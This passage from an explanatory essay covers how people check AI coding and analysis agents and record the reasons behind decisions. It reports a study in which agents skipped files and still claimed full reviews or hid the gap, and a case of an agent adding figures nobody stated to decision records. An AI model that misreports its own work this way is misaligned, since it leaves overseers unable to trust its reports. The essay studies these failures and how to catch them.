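Automatic tests reduce the work of checking, but they cover only what their writer thought to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with manual review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to its project.

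Four of the 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated they still needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. One also had a fault in its main function that the tests missed.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written changes mixed with human-written ones, with none of them labelled. The projects had already merged all of the human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted for how strict they were. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would.

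Newer models still fall short of what maintainers want. On *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A change earns points for meeting criteria based on maintainers' standards but gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, so the scores are not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models five times each on 100 tasks written by engineers. Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks in all five runs.

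Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult, and a typical solution changed 471 lines. The human changes in METR's follow-up averaged about 17 lines. These results therefore can't show how fast agents have improved since 2025, but they show that the best models still submit work that an expert would send back.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that in popular open-source projects, merged code from agents needed no more follow-up work per line over the next 90 days than merged code from people. This code had already passed the projects' review, so the result is a good reason to trust agent code that has been reviewed, but it doesn't show that projects could skip review.

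### What better models change

Newer models are better than all those used in Schwartz's project, the think-aloud study and METR's two studies. The older models' limitations caused many of the faults in those cases, so current agents are probably less likely to skip half a list of tasks, lose a factor of two or omit the documentation. Someone who still checks mainly for the mistakes agents made in 2025 will waste time and may miss newer ones.

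Agents still sometimes claim to have checked work that they haven't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. Each set was small enough for the model to take in all at once, yet in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

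Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long, thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in everyday work. But among incomplete reviews, the more capable models were no more honest than the weaker ones, so using a more capable model may not solve this problem alone.

Other lessons depend on how much effort checking takes, whatever the model. In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike X Cohen describes supervising Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Schwartz's, on a study of typing errors in data covering 236 million keystrokes. Claude reported that people held keys for about 85 milliseconds less before a mistake. When Cohen looked at the full distribution, he saw that the median had barely changed. A small group of unusual events, caused by keyboard mechanics, had lowered the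 mean. He checked so much of the work that he isn't sure Claude saved him any time.

Schwartz saved months because checking his calculation took far less time than doing it would have, while Cohen may have needed about as long to check the work as to do it. A better model would help both by making fewer mistakes, but each would still need to look at the evidence to know there were no mistakes.

Fewer mistakes also make checking less rewarding. If each result takes an hour to check, a reviewer finds an error about every three hours when one result in three is wrong, but only about every 50 hours when one in 50 is wrong. The reviewer's attention may fade long before then. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. This is weak evidence because the second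 group had only six people, but it fits older research on people who monitor reliable machines. A person could reasonably check a better agent less often, provided they decide in advance which results still need a full check.

### A procedure for checking

The easiest first check is to compare the agent's report with the log of what it did. If the agent says it reviewed ten files, the log should show that it opened ten. This takes no knowledge of the subject and a short program can do it, but the log can't show whether the agent understood what it read.

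The person should then list specific ways the result could be wrong and choose a test for each, preferably before seeing the answer. Suppose the fund in the analyst's records split its shares two for one in 2019, which doubled the number of shares and halved the price of each. Data suppliers often adjust earlier prices for a split. If the agent multiplies those adjusted prices by unadjusted share counts, dollar volume before the split will be half its true level and growth will look too high. Running the code again would give the same wrong answer, but comparing the weeks before and after the split would show a sudden jump in dollar volume.

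The check itself is also worth testing. Pigott confirmed that each task's automatic grader gave full marks to a correct solution and none to untouched code. The analyst can similarly put a known error into a copy of the records and see whether the check finds it.

When nobody knows the answer to the real question, it helps to test limiting cases, where the answer is known. For example, the analyst could replace the volumes with an invented series that grows by exactly 5% a year and confirm that the code returns 5%. This tests the trend calculation but not the split, because the invented series contains no split.

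A limiting-case check can also pass for the wrong reason, as Schwartz found. An analyst might check that growth in dollar volume roughly equals growth in share volume plus growth in price. If the agent calculated dollar volume by multiplying shares by price, the two sides will agree even when it has mishandled a stock split. The analyst needs a dollar-volume figure from another source, such as the exchange's own total for one year.

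### Using a second model

Schwartz had Claude write out its calculations in detail, then had GPT and Gemini check them. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral. If all three agreed, the result was probably right, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms.

A simple formula shows why adding more models may not fix this. Suppose a share c of errors falls in a gap that all the models have, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. Each model misses any other error with probability m, independently of the rest. The chance that k checkers all miss an error is

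c + (1 − c) × mᵏ

If c is 10% and m is 20%, one checker misses 28% of errors, two miss about 14% and three miss about 11%. Adding more models never brings the figure below 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the second checker helps much more than the fifth. To find the remaining errors, the person needs a source without the same gap, such as a published result, a new measurement or an expert who knows the convention.

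The second model should get the question and the data before it sees the first model's answer, so that it has to work out its own. A new session of the same model can also help, as it did for Mike Cohen, though it probably shares more gaps with the first session than a different model would.

Schwartz kept asking Claude to check again until it found nothing new. That is weak evidence that the work is finished, because Claude had also found nothing wrong with the false uncertainty band. Two separate reviews give a better estimate of how many errors remain. If the analyst finds ten errors and a second model finds eight, four of which the analyst also found, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of error, the true number is higher.

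### How deep to go

Nobody can check everything as closely as Schwartz checked his formula. A check is worth doing when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × hours of damage avoided > hours spent checking

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the dollar volumes are wrong, a two-hour check would catch the error 80% of the time, and an undetected error would waste 100 hours. On average, the check would save four hours, twice the time it takes.

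| Part of the fund analysis | Consequence of an error | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Chart labels | Small and easy to see | A quick look |
| Joined files | Could affect every total | Automatic comparison with the originals |
| Dollar volumes | Would distort the whole trend without any warning | Recalculate several days by hand, inspect the split and compare with an outside total |
| Treatment of extreme days | Could change the advice to clients | Look at the days themselves and run the alternatives |
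| Final wording | Hard to correct once clients have read it | Compare every claim with its number |

For repetitive work, the analyst can check a random sample. If 30 randomly chosen rows contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 10%. That may be good enough for a rough summary, but not for a list of payments. Sampling also won't find a single mistake in a central formula, so the formula needs its own check.

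When the agent's work fails a check, the person must decide whether to ask for a correction or take the work back. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends taking back control of the output and reconsidering how the task was set up. That makes sense when the error suggests there are others like it, as invented figures in one row would. A single misread date may need only a correction and a search for similar errors.

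Sometimes the person can't think of any test that would expose a wrong answer. Schwartz avoided this by choosing a problem he could have solved himself. Someone working outside their field can ask an expert for the standard checks before the agent starts, then have the agent run them. Listing the checks may take the expert only a few minutes.

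## Recording reasons as well as results

Once an analysis passes its checks, people tend to file the result and close the session. The reasons for the result then remain only in someone's memory and in a long transcript that nobody is likely to reopen. Anyone who picks up the work later, whether a colleague or an agent in a new session, needs some of those reasons to use the result properly.

### One experiment, recorded twice

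Suppose the analyst with the fund records wants to know whether a few extreme days explain the growth in trading. The agent fits the trend to all the days, then again without the 20 most extreme. The project folder might end up with this record:

> Removing the 20 most extreme days changes estimated growth in dollar volume from 6.1% to 5.8% a year. Extreme days do not affect the result. We kept all the days.

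Or it might contain this one:

> Clients are asking whether the fund can absorb larger orders than in 2015, so we checked whether a few unusual days explain the growth we are about to report. They do not, since removing the 20 most extreme days lowers the estimate only from 6.1% to 5.8% a year. We tested average growth, not trading in a crisis. The agent proposed leaving these days out of the main analysis, but on 3 March, before seeing either estimate, the analyst decided to keep them because clients are most likely to need to sell on such days. We rejected capping the values because any cap would have been arbitrary. Fourteen of the 20 days are in March 2020. On two others, in 2017, our volume is exactly twice the exchange's figure, perhaps because of duplicated rows. Ordinary days could have duplicates too, but nobody has checked.

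Both records are accurate, but they are useful for different things:

| What someone wants to do later | With the short record | With the long record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation | Can do so from the code | Can do so from the code |
| Study trading in a market panic | May take it as permission to drop extreme days | Knows that the test covered only average growth |
| Cap the extreme values | Can't tell whether anyone considered it | Knows why the analyst rejected it |
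| Find out why the totals look too high | Has nowhere to start | Can start with the two days in 2017 |
| Challenge the decision | Doesn't know who made it or why | Can dispute the reason, or ask the analyst |

If a client asks a year later whether the fund could absorb a large sale during a panic, a fresh agent might read that extreme days do not affect the result and so leave out the days the client is asking about. A colleague could ask the analyst, if the analyst still works there and remembers, but the agent has only the files.

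### What resists writing down

The long record still doesn't explain how the analyst came to suspect the two days in 2017. Perhaps the days looked wrong to someone who had scrolled through thousands of rows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a face among thousands, for example, but usually can't explain how.

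Naur (1985) made a similar argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building*. He thought that the main product of programming was the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the program's text and documentation were secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, justify each part of it, and see how best to change it when new demands arise. Seeing how to change it depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that noticing such resemblances, like recognising a tune, could not be reduced to rules.

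His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group of programmers had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. In several major cases, they proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other people later took over the compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

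Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". That claim goes further than his evidence, a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. The claim also follows partly from his definition. If having the theory means being ready for any new question, no document can contain it. But a writer can still record answers to the questions they foresee.

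*Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view to Naur. Coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so it argues that the theory must be kept outside them, mainly in code, which people can inspect and run. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also starts from the fact that the model does not learn, but concludes that the programmer must hold the theory.

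The analyst's code preserves the decision to keep the extreme days, and an automatic test could stop anyone from dropping them by accident. But the code would be the same whether the analyst had rejected capping those days for a good reason or had never thought of it.

### What research papers leave out

Published papers explain more than code does, but they also omit much of how the work happened. According to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), papers tell a linear story that leaves out failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and changes of direction, and they also omit details that a reader would need to repeat the work. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them.

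Liu and colleagues describe these missing details as tacit knowledge, but many are tacit only because nobody wrote them down. An author could add a missing training setting in seconds. It is much harder to explain how an experienced researcher recognises a promising result, and a better format for papers won't change that.

Papers also leave out people's decisions to accept, reject or revise proposals. Liu and colleagues consider these decisions valuable evidence of what good research looks like, especially once agents do most of the routine work.

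One proposal is to replace the research paper with a folder of linked files that agents can search and run. One part contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, another contains the code, with a reason for each setting, and a third holds the raw results. A branching tree records the project's questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. An entry for a decision lists the alternatives and the evidence, while one for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

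To save researchers from writing all this, an agent goes through the conversation at the end of each session and files the important parts. It labels each entry as coming from the user, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI or revised by the user. A suggestion from the AI keeps that label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Most analysts in the farming-cooperative trial left the agent's part in their choices out of their accounts, and labels like these would have preserved it.

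Liu and colleagues compared the format with conventional papers and code by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions and reproduce results from each:

| Test | New format | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about results and methods | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Questions about settings and other details | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Questions about failed attempts | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All 450 questions | 93.7% | 72.4% |
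| Reproducing results, weighted by difficulty | 64.4% | 57.4% |

The largest gap is the least surprising, because the conventional papers had no record of failures. For the tests on real papers, Liu and colleagues built the new format's folders partly from the experts' lists of requirements, which contain details missing from the papers. They then scored the reproductions against requirements of the same kind, so some of the improvement came from the extra information rather than the format. On questions that the 23 real papers could answer, the scores were much closer, at 96.7% and 89.8%.

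They also tested whether a record of failures helps an agent improve on earlier work. On all five open-ended tasks, the agent with the record made a useful start sooner. In one, it settled on a good approach after nine minutes, while the agent without the record took more than six hours to notice the same idea. In another, the agent without the record tried an approach, gave it up, and tried it again more than five hours later, having forgotten the failure.

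But the agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, it kept to a design recommended in the record, while the agent without the record invented a data compression method that wasn't in it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better with the record on both of those tasks. A list of past failures and successes may therefore hold back an agent that could have found something better without it. Noting which model failed and under what conditions would help a later agent decide when to try again.

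These experiments used records that Liu and colleagues compiled from finished papers and agents' logs. The experiments don't show whether a record of people's decisions to accept or reject an agent's proposals would help anyone.

### Abandoned routes that shaped the result

A failed attempt can also explain how a study arrived at its final subject. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) describes developing two papers, one with Claude Opus 5 and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same 843-turn record of a person building a mobile app with an AI. Both began with the question of how people keep a long project going when the AI forgets earlier parts of it.

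Claude first proposed dividing the project into separate episodes of work on continuity. Çögenli objected that this split up the process, and Claude then found that 53% of the acts that settled a decision fell outside the episodes. They abandoned the episodes as the main unit of analysis, and the paper became a study of the work people do throughout a project to keep the collaboration usable.

The ChatGPT project tested whether long breaks caused the problems. Work resumed smoothly after a gap of about 50 days, and problems arose without comparable breaks, so that explanation failed. The paper came to focus on the project's changing state and how much of it the AI could use.

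The same person took part in both projects and analysed them afterwards, so the comparison can't show that the choice of model caused the difference. But it shows why deleting a failed attempt from the record can weaken a finding. The failure to separate out the work on continuity is part of the evidence that this work is spread throughout the project.

### How teams lose their reasons

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, found that people left reasons unrecorded in three settings, including the researchers' own group at Microsoft Research. In the first setting, an agent asked a small scientific team structured questions before each analysis of biological data, and three members gave three different answers to one question. The team settled such disagreements by talking around the screen, but did not record much of that discussion in the prompt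 or the project files. When someone passed on an agent's analysis, the next person often learned what the agent had done but not why.

The second was a machine-learning team whose quarterly and fortnightly slides recorded its priorities and completed work. They rarely included the trade-offs or rejected alternatives, which were left to the memories of those who had attended the meetings. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while interpreting it differently. Agents widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one member understood.

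Lindley's own group recorded far more, keeping goals, specifications and a transcript of every meeting in a shared folder that agents could read. By the time of writing it had 186 transcripts, and it was hard to know which ones an agent was using. The group's thinking had changed but its written goals had not, and agents consulted those goals first. These are small qualitative studies, but the third case is a warning that a team can record nearly everything and still give its agents outdated reasons.

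Agents can also bury the original purpose in text. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, describe someone who uses an agent to turn a three-line need into a forty-page document. The next person has another agent reduce it to five bullet points. Nobody reads the whole document, and the original intent is lost. This is an argument, and they have not measured how often it happens, but it is easy to imagine with the fund. "Measure volume in dollars, because clients place orders in dollars" could become two pages on market liquidity and then be summarised as "measure volume in dollars". An agent that later works on how often investors trade their holdings would have no reason to question the unit.

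The simplest remedy is to pass on the original three lines, unedited, with anything an agent produces from them. Tacheny and colleagues propose a fuller method in which a small group agrees on a written intent before any agent builds anything. Reviewers write their verdicts before they meet so they don't influence one another. The group keeps its reasons with its decisions, and no change counts as finished until someone has updated the team's knowledge base. About ten people at Ni2, a software company, have used the method since early 2026. Most team members describe it positively, but the researchers have not yet run their planned controlled experiment.

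*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes two problems that teams may confuse. Cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding, and intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. Storey describes a student team that stalled in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking its product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written down the reasons.

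Having an agent write the missing documents might reduce the second debt but hide the first. Storey warns that such documents can give the appearance of understanding when nobody has gained any. Her prototype, described in *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), therefore lets AI suggest links between user needs, decisions, code and open questions, but leaves people to decide what matters and write the explanation.

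### Decision records

Software teams already have a compact format for recording reasons, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard introduced in 2011. Each record is a short text file that sets out one significant decision, its context, its status and its consequences. When the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded instead of deleting it. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes architects in a focus group who used AI to generate these records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons in them.

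Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives an example from a widely used tool that frees disk space on machines that run automatic software tests. After a break from maintaining it, Lumbroso found that too many of the reasons for its design "lived only in my head" and started writing them down. One record includes a recommendation that Lumbroso withdrew after someone tested an assumption it made about the code and found it was false. Because the record includes both the mistake and the correction, the next person to have the same idea can see why it fails.

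A record is less useful if it leaves out the earlier decisions it depends on. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) propose testing for such a dependency by asking whether reversing the earlier decision would force a review of the later one. They had two language models apply this test to 60 decisions from open-source projects. The models agreed on how to classify 58 dependencies, and in 16 of these the later record did not refer to the earlier decision.

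The analyst, for example, chose logarithms in the belief that clients read growth as a percentage. If the firm starts reporting growth in dollars, someone should reconsider that choice, but they would know to do so only if the reason for it was recorded.

Agents can help find links between decisions. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, found about 85% of the dependencies, and about 68% of its suggestions were right. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three decisions that were out of date because another had been reversed, although their search was incomplete. Missing links may therefore cause trouble less often than one might expect.

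### A log and a summary for the next agent

Decision records cover the major choices, but an agent starting a new session also needs the project's current state. A common practice is to keep a log and a summary in separate files. The log holds dated entries on what the person and the agent tried, noticed and decided, and nobody rewrites old entries. The summary is about a page on the current aim, the decisions in force and the open questions, with a pointer from each decision to its log entry. The agent reads the summary first and opens the log when it needs the reasons.

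The log and the summary each make up for a weakness in the other. A log soon becomes too long to read at the start of every session, as Lindley's group found with its transcripts. A summary loses detail each time someone rewrites it, and so does a long conversation when an agent condenses it to make room for more. If the agent drops the reason for keeping extreme days when it condenses the conversation, the analyst can recover it from the log.

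The summary has to stay short and current. Lindley and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which background files made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. An outdated summary can be worse than none, because the agent will follow decisions that the team has dropped. The analyst can ask the agent to update both files at the end of each session, then read the one-page summary. As with a brief, the most important decisions also need an automatic check.

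### Asking at the moment of decision

People often give poor reasons when they have to think of them unprompted. In *CLEARFAIRY*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that follows a designer's words, actions and design during the work, and asks a short question when an explanation seems insufficient. As it learns from the answers, it starts suggesting reasons that the designer can accept, edit or reject. Twelve professional interface designers each completed web-design tasks both with the tool and with the usual method of thinking aloud.

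Son and colleagues count an explanation as strong if it refers to the situation, draws on earlier knowledge or compares alternatives. "The title didn't stand out from the text below it" would be strong, but "I like it better" would be weak. With ClearFairy, 83.2% of decision steps had strong explanations, compared with 13.9% without it, and the designers did not find the work more mentally demanding. They accepted 85% of the reasons it suggested, unchanged or after editing.

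An explanation can be strong by this definition without being true. The designers reported that the suggestions helped them recall deeper reasons, but someone who had chosen a colour on instinct might also accept a suggested reason because it sounds professional. Asking for a reason is safer than suggesting one, so an agent working for the fund analyst could ask "Why keep these days?" and wait for an answer before offering any reasons of its own.

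Agents that write records without asking anyone can introduce other errors. *GADR* (2026) describes an agent that drafts decision records from meeting transcripts. For a game project, the agent wrote that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, though nobody had mentioned either figure. It also sometimes recorded a tentative idea as a decision. The students whose meetings it processed agreed with 52 of the 55 decisions it extracted, which suggests that most were right, but people reviewing their own projects may not notice a plausible addition. The person who made a decision should therefore check the record soon afterwards, while they still remember what was said.

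### Whether full records are worth the time

People often object that records take time to write and nobody reads them. Research on design rationale, the study of how designers record their reasons, largely supports this objection. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* explains that designers find documentation dull and get little from it because they already know why they made their choices. Most of the benefit goes to people who come later. In discussions described in *Engineering Decisions in MBSE* (2026), Airbus engineers were similarly concerned that documenting reasons separately added to their workload and interfered with their main work.

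The case for keeping records also rests more on experience than on trials. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 sources by practitioners, who recommend preserving the reasons for design decisions. The paper calls for research on whether this and their other remedies work.

Agents weaken the objection because they can draft a log from a conversation that already exists and read it at the start of every session, so a record is less likely to go unread. But when logs take so little effort to write, they can grow too long for people to read carefully. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system that automatically records the routine assumptions an agent makes as it writes code, since there are too many for people to document. A person who had to read them all could easily miss the one about dollars and shares.

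A record is worth a person's time when

chance that someone needs it × chance that they find and read it × hours it saves them > hours spent writing it

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone will question the treatment of extreme days, and a one-in-two chance that they will then find the record. If working out the reason again would take five hours, the record saves half an hour on average and takes ten minutes to write. Recording why a chart is a certain colour would save almost no time. This calculation counts everyone's hours equally, but the analyst spends the ten minutes and a colleague gets the benefit. A manager who wants records therefore has to treat writing them as part of the job.

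Lindley and colleagues propose keeping reasoning only if a decision would be hard to assess without it. The reason for choosing dollars passes this test, while a long exchange about how to join the files does not, because anyone can check the totals. The Airbus discussions suggested a similar rule of recording decisions that people will probably question, revisit or reuse.

Neither rule works as well for odd observations, because nobody can predict which ones will matter. The two strange days in 2017 might never come up again, or they might be the first sign of a fault in the whole dataset. It makes sense to let the agent log such observations automatically and save the person's effort for the few decisions that need a proper explanation.

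### A short template

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, suggests a way to decide what belongs in a record: remove one item and ask what a reader can no longer do. A reader should be able to explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Applied to research with agents, the test supports a template of seven lines:

| Line in the record | What a reader can't do without it |
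|---|---|
| The question, and who needed the answer | Tell whether the result fits a new purpose |
| The decision, and what it does not cover | Know where to stop relying on it |
| The options rejected, with a reason for each | Avoid repeating them, or see when one deserves another try |
| The earlier decisions and beliefs it depends on | Notice when a change elsewhere makes it outdated |
| Anything odd that nobody has explained | Connect it with a later problem |
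| The main doubt, and what would change the decision | Know which new evidence matters |
| Who proposed it, who decided, and when | Ask or challenge the right person, and tell whether they had already seen the result |

Most decisions need only a sentence per line of the template, and "none considered" is an honest entry for rejected options. Brandes built automatic checks for a similar format and found that a false record could pass all of them. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or even falsifying records that were used to hold people to account. People will probably admit more doubts if managers don't use the record to assign blame.

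### Reasons written afterwards

Reasons are most reliable when people write them down at the time of the decision. As Brandes points out, a later account may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. Similarly, American courts judge a government agency's action by the grounds it gave when it acted, and treat new reasons given later with suspicion.

The risk may be greater with agents because they easily produce convincing explanations. If the analyst asks in a new session why an earlier one used logarithms, the agent won't remember the choice and can only infer a likely reason from the code and any saved notes. It may produce a good argument for logarithms even if it originally used them out of habit.

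An invented reason can still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether the decision was sound. If clients do read growth as a percentage, that is a good argument for logarithms, regardless of who thought of it or when. But an invented reason would mislead someone trying to learn how experienced analysts decide, or how much influence the agent had. A reason added a month later should therefore have its own date and be labelled "reconstructed", so that readers can judge the argument without mistaking it for a record of how the decision was made.
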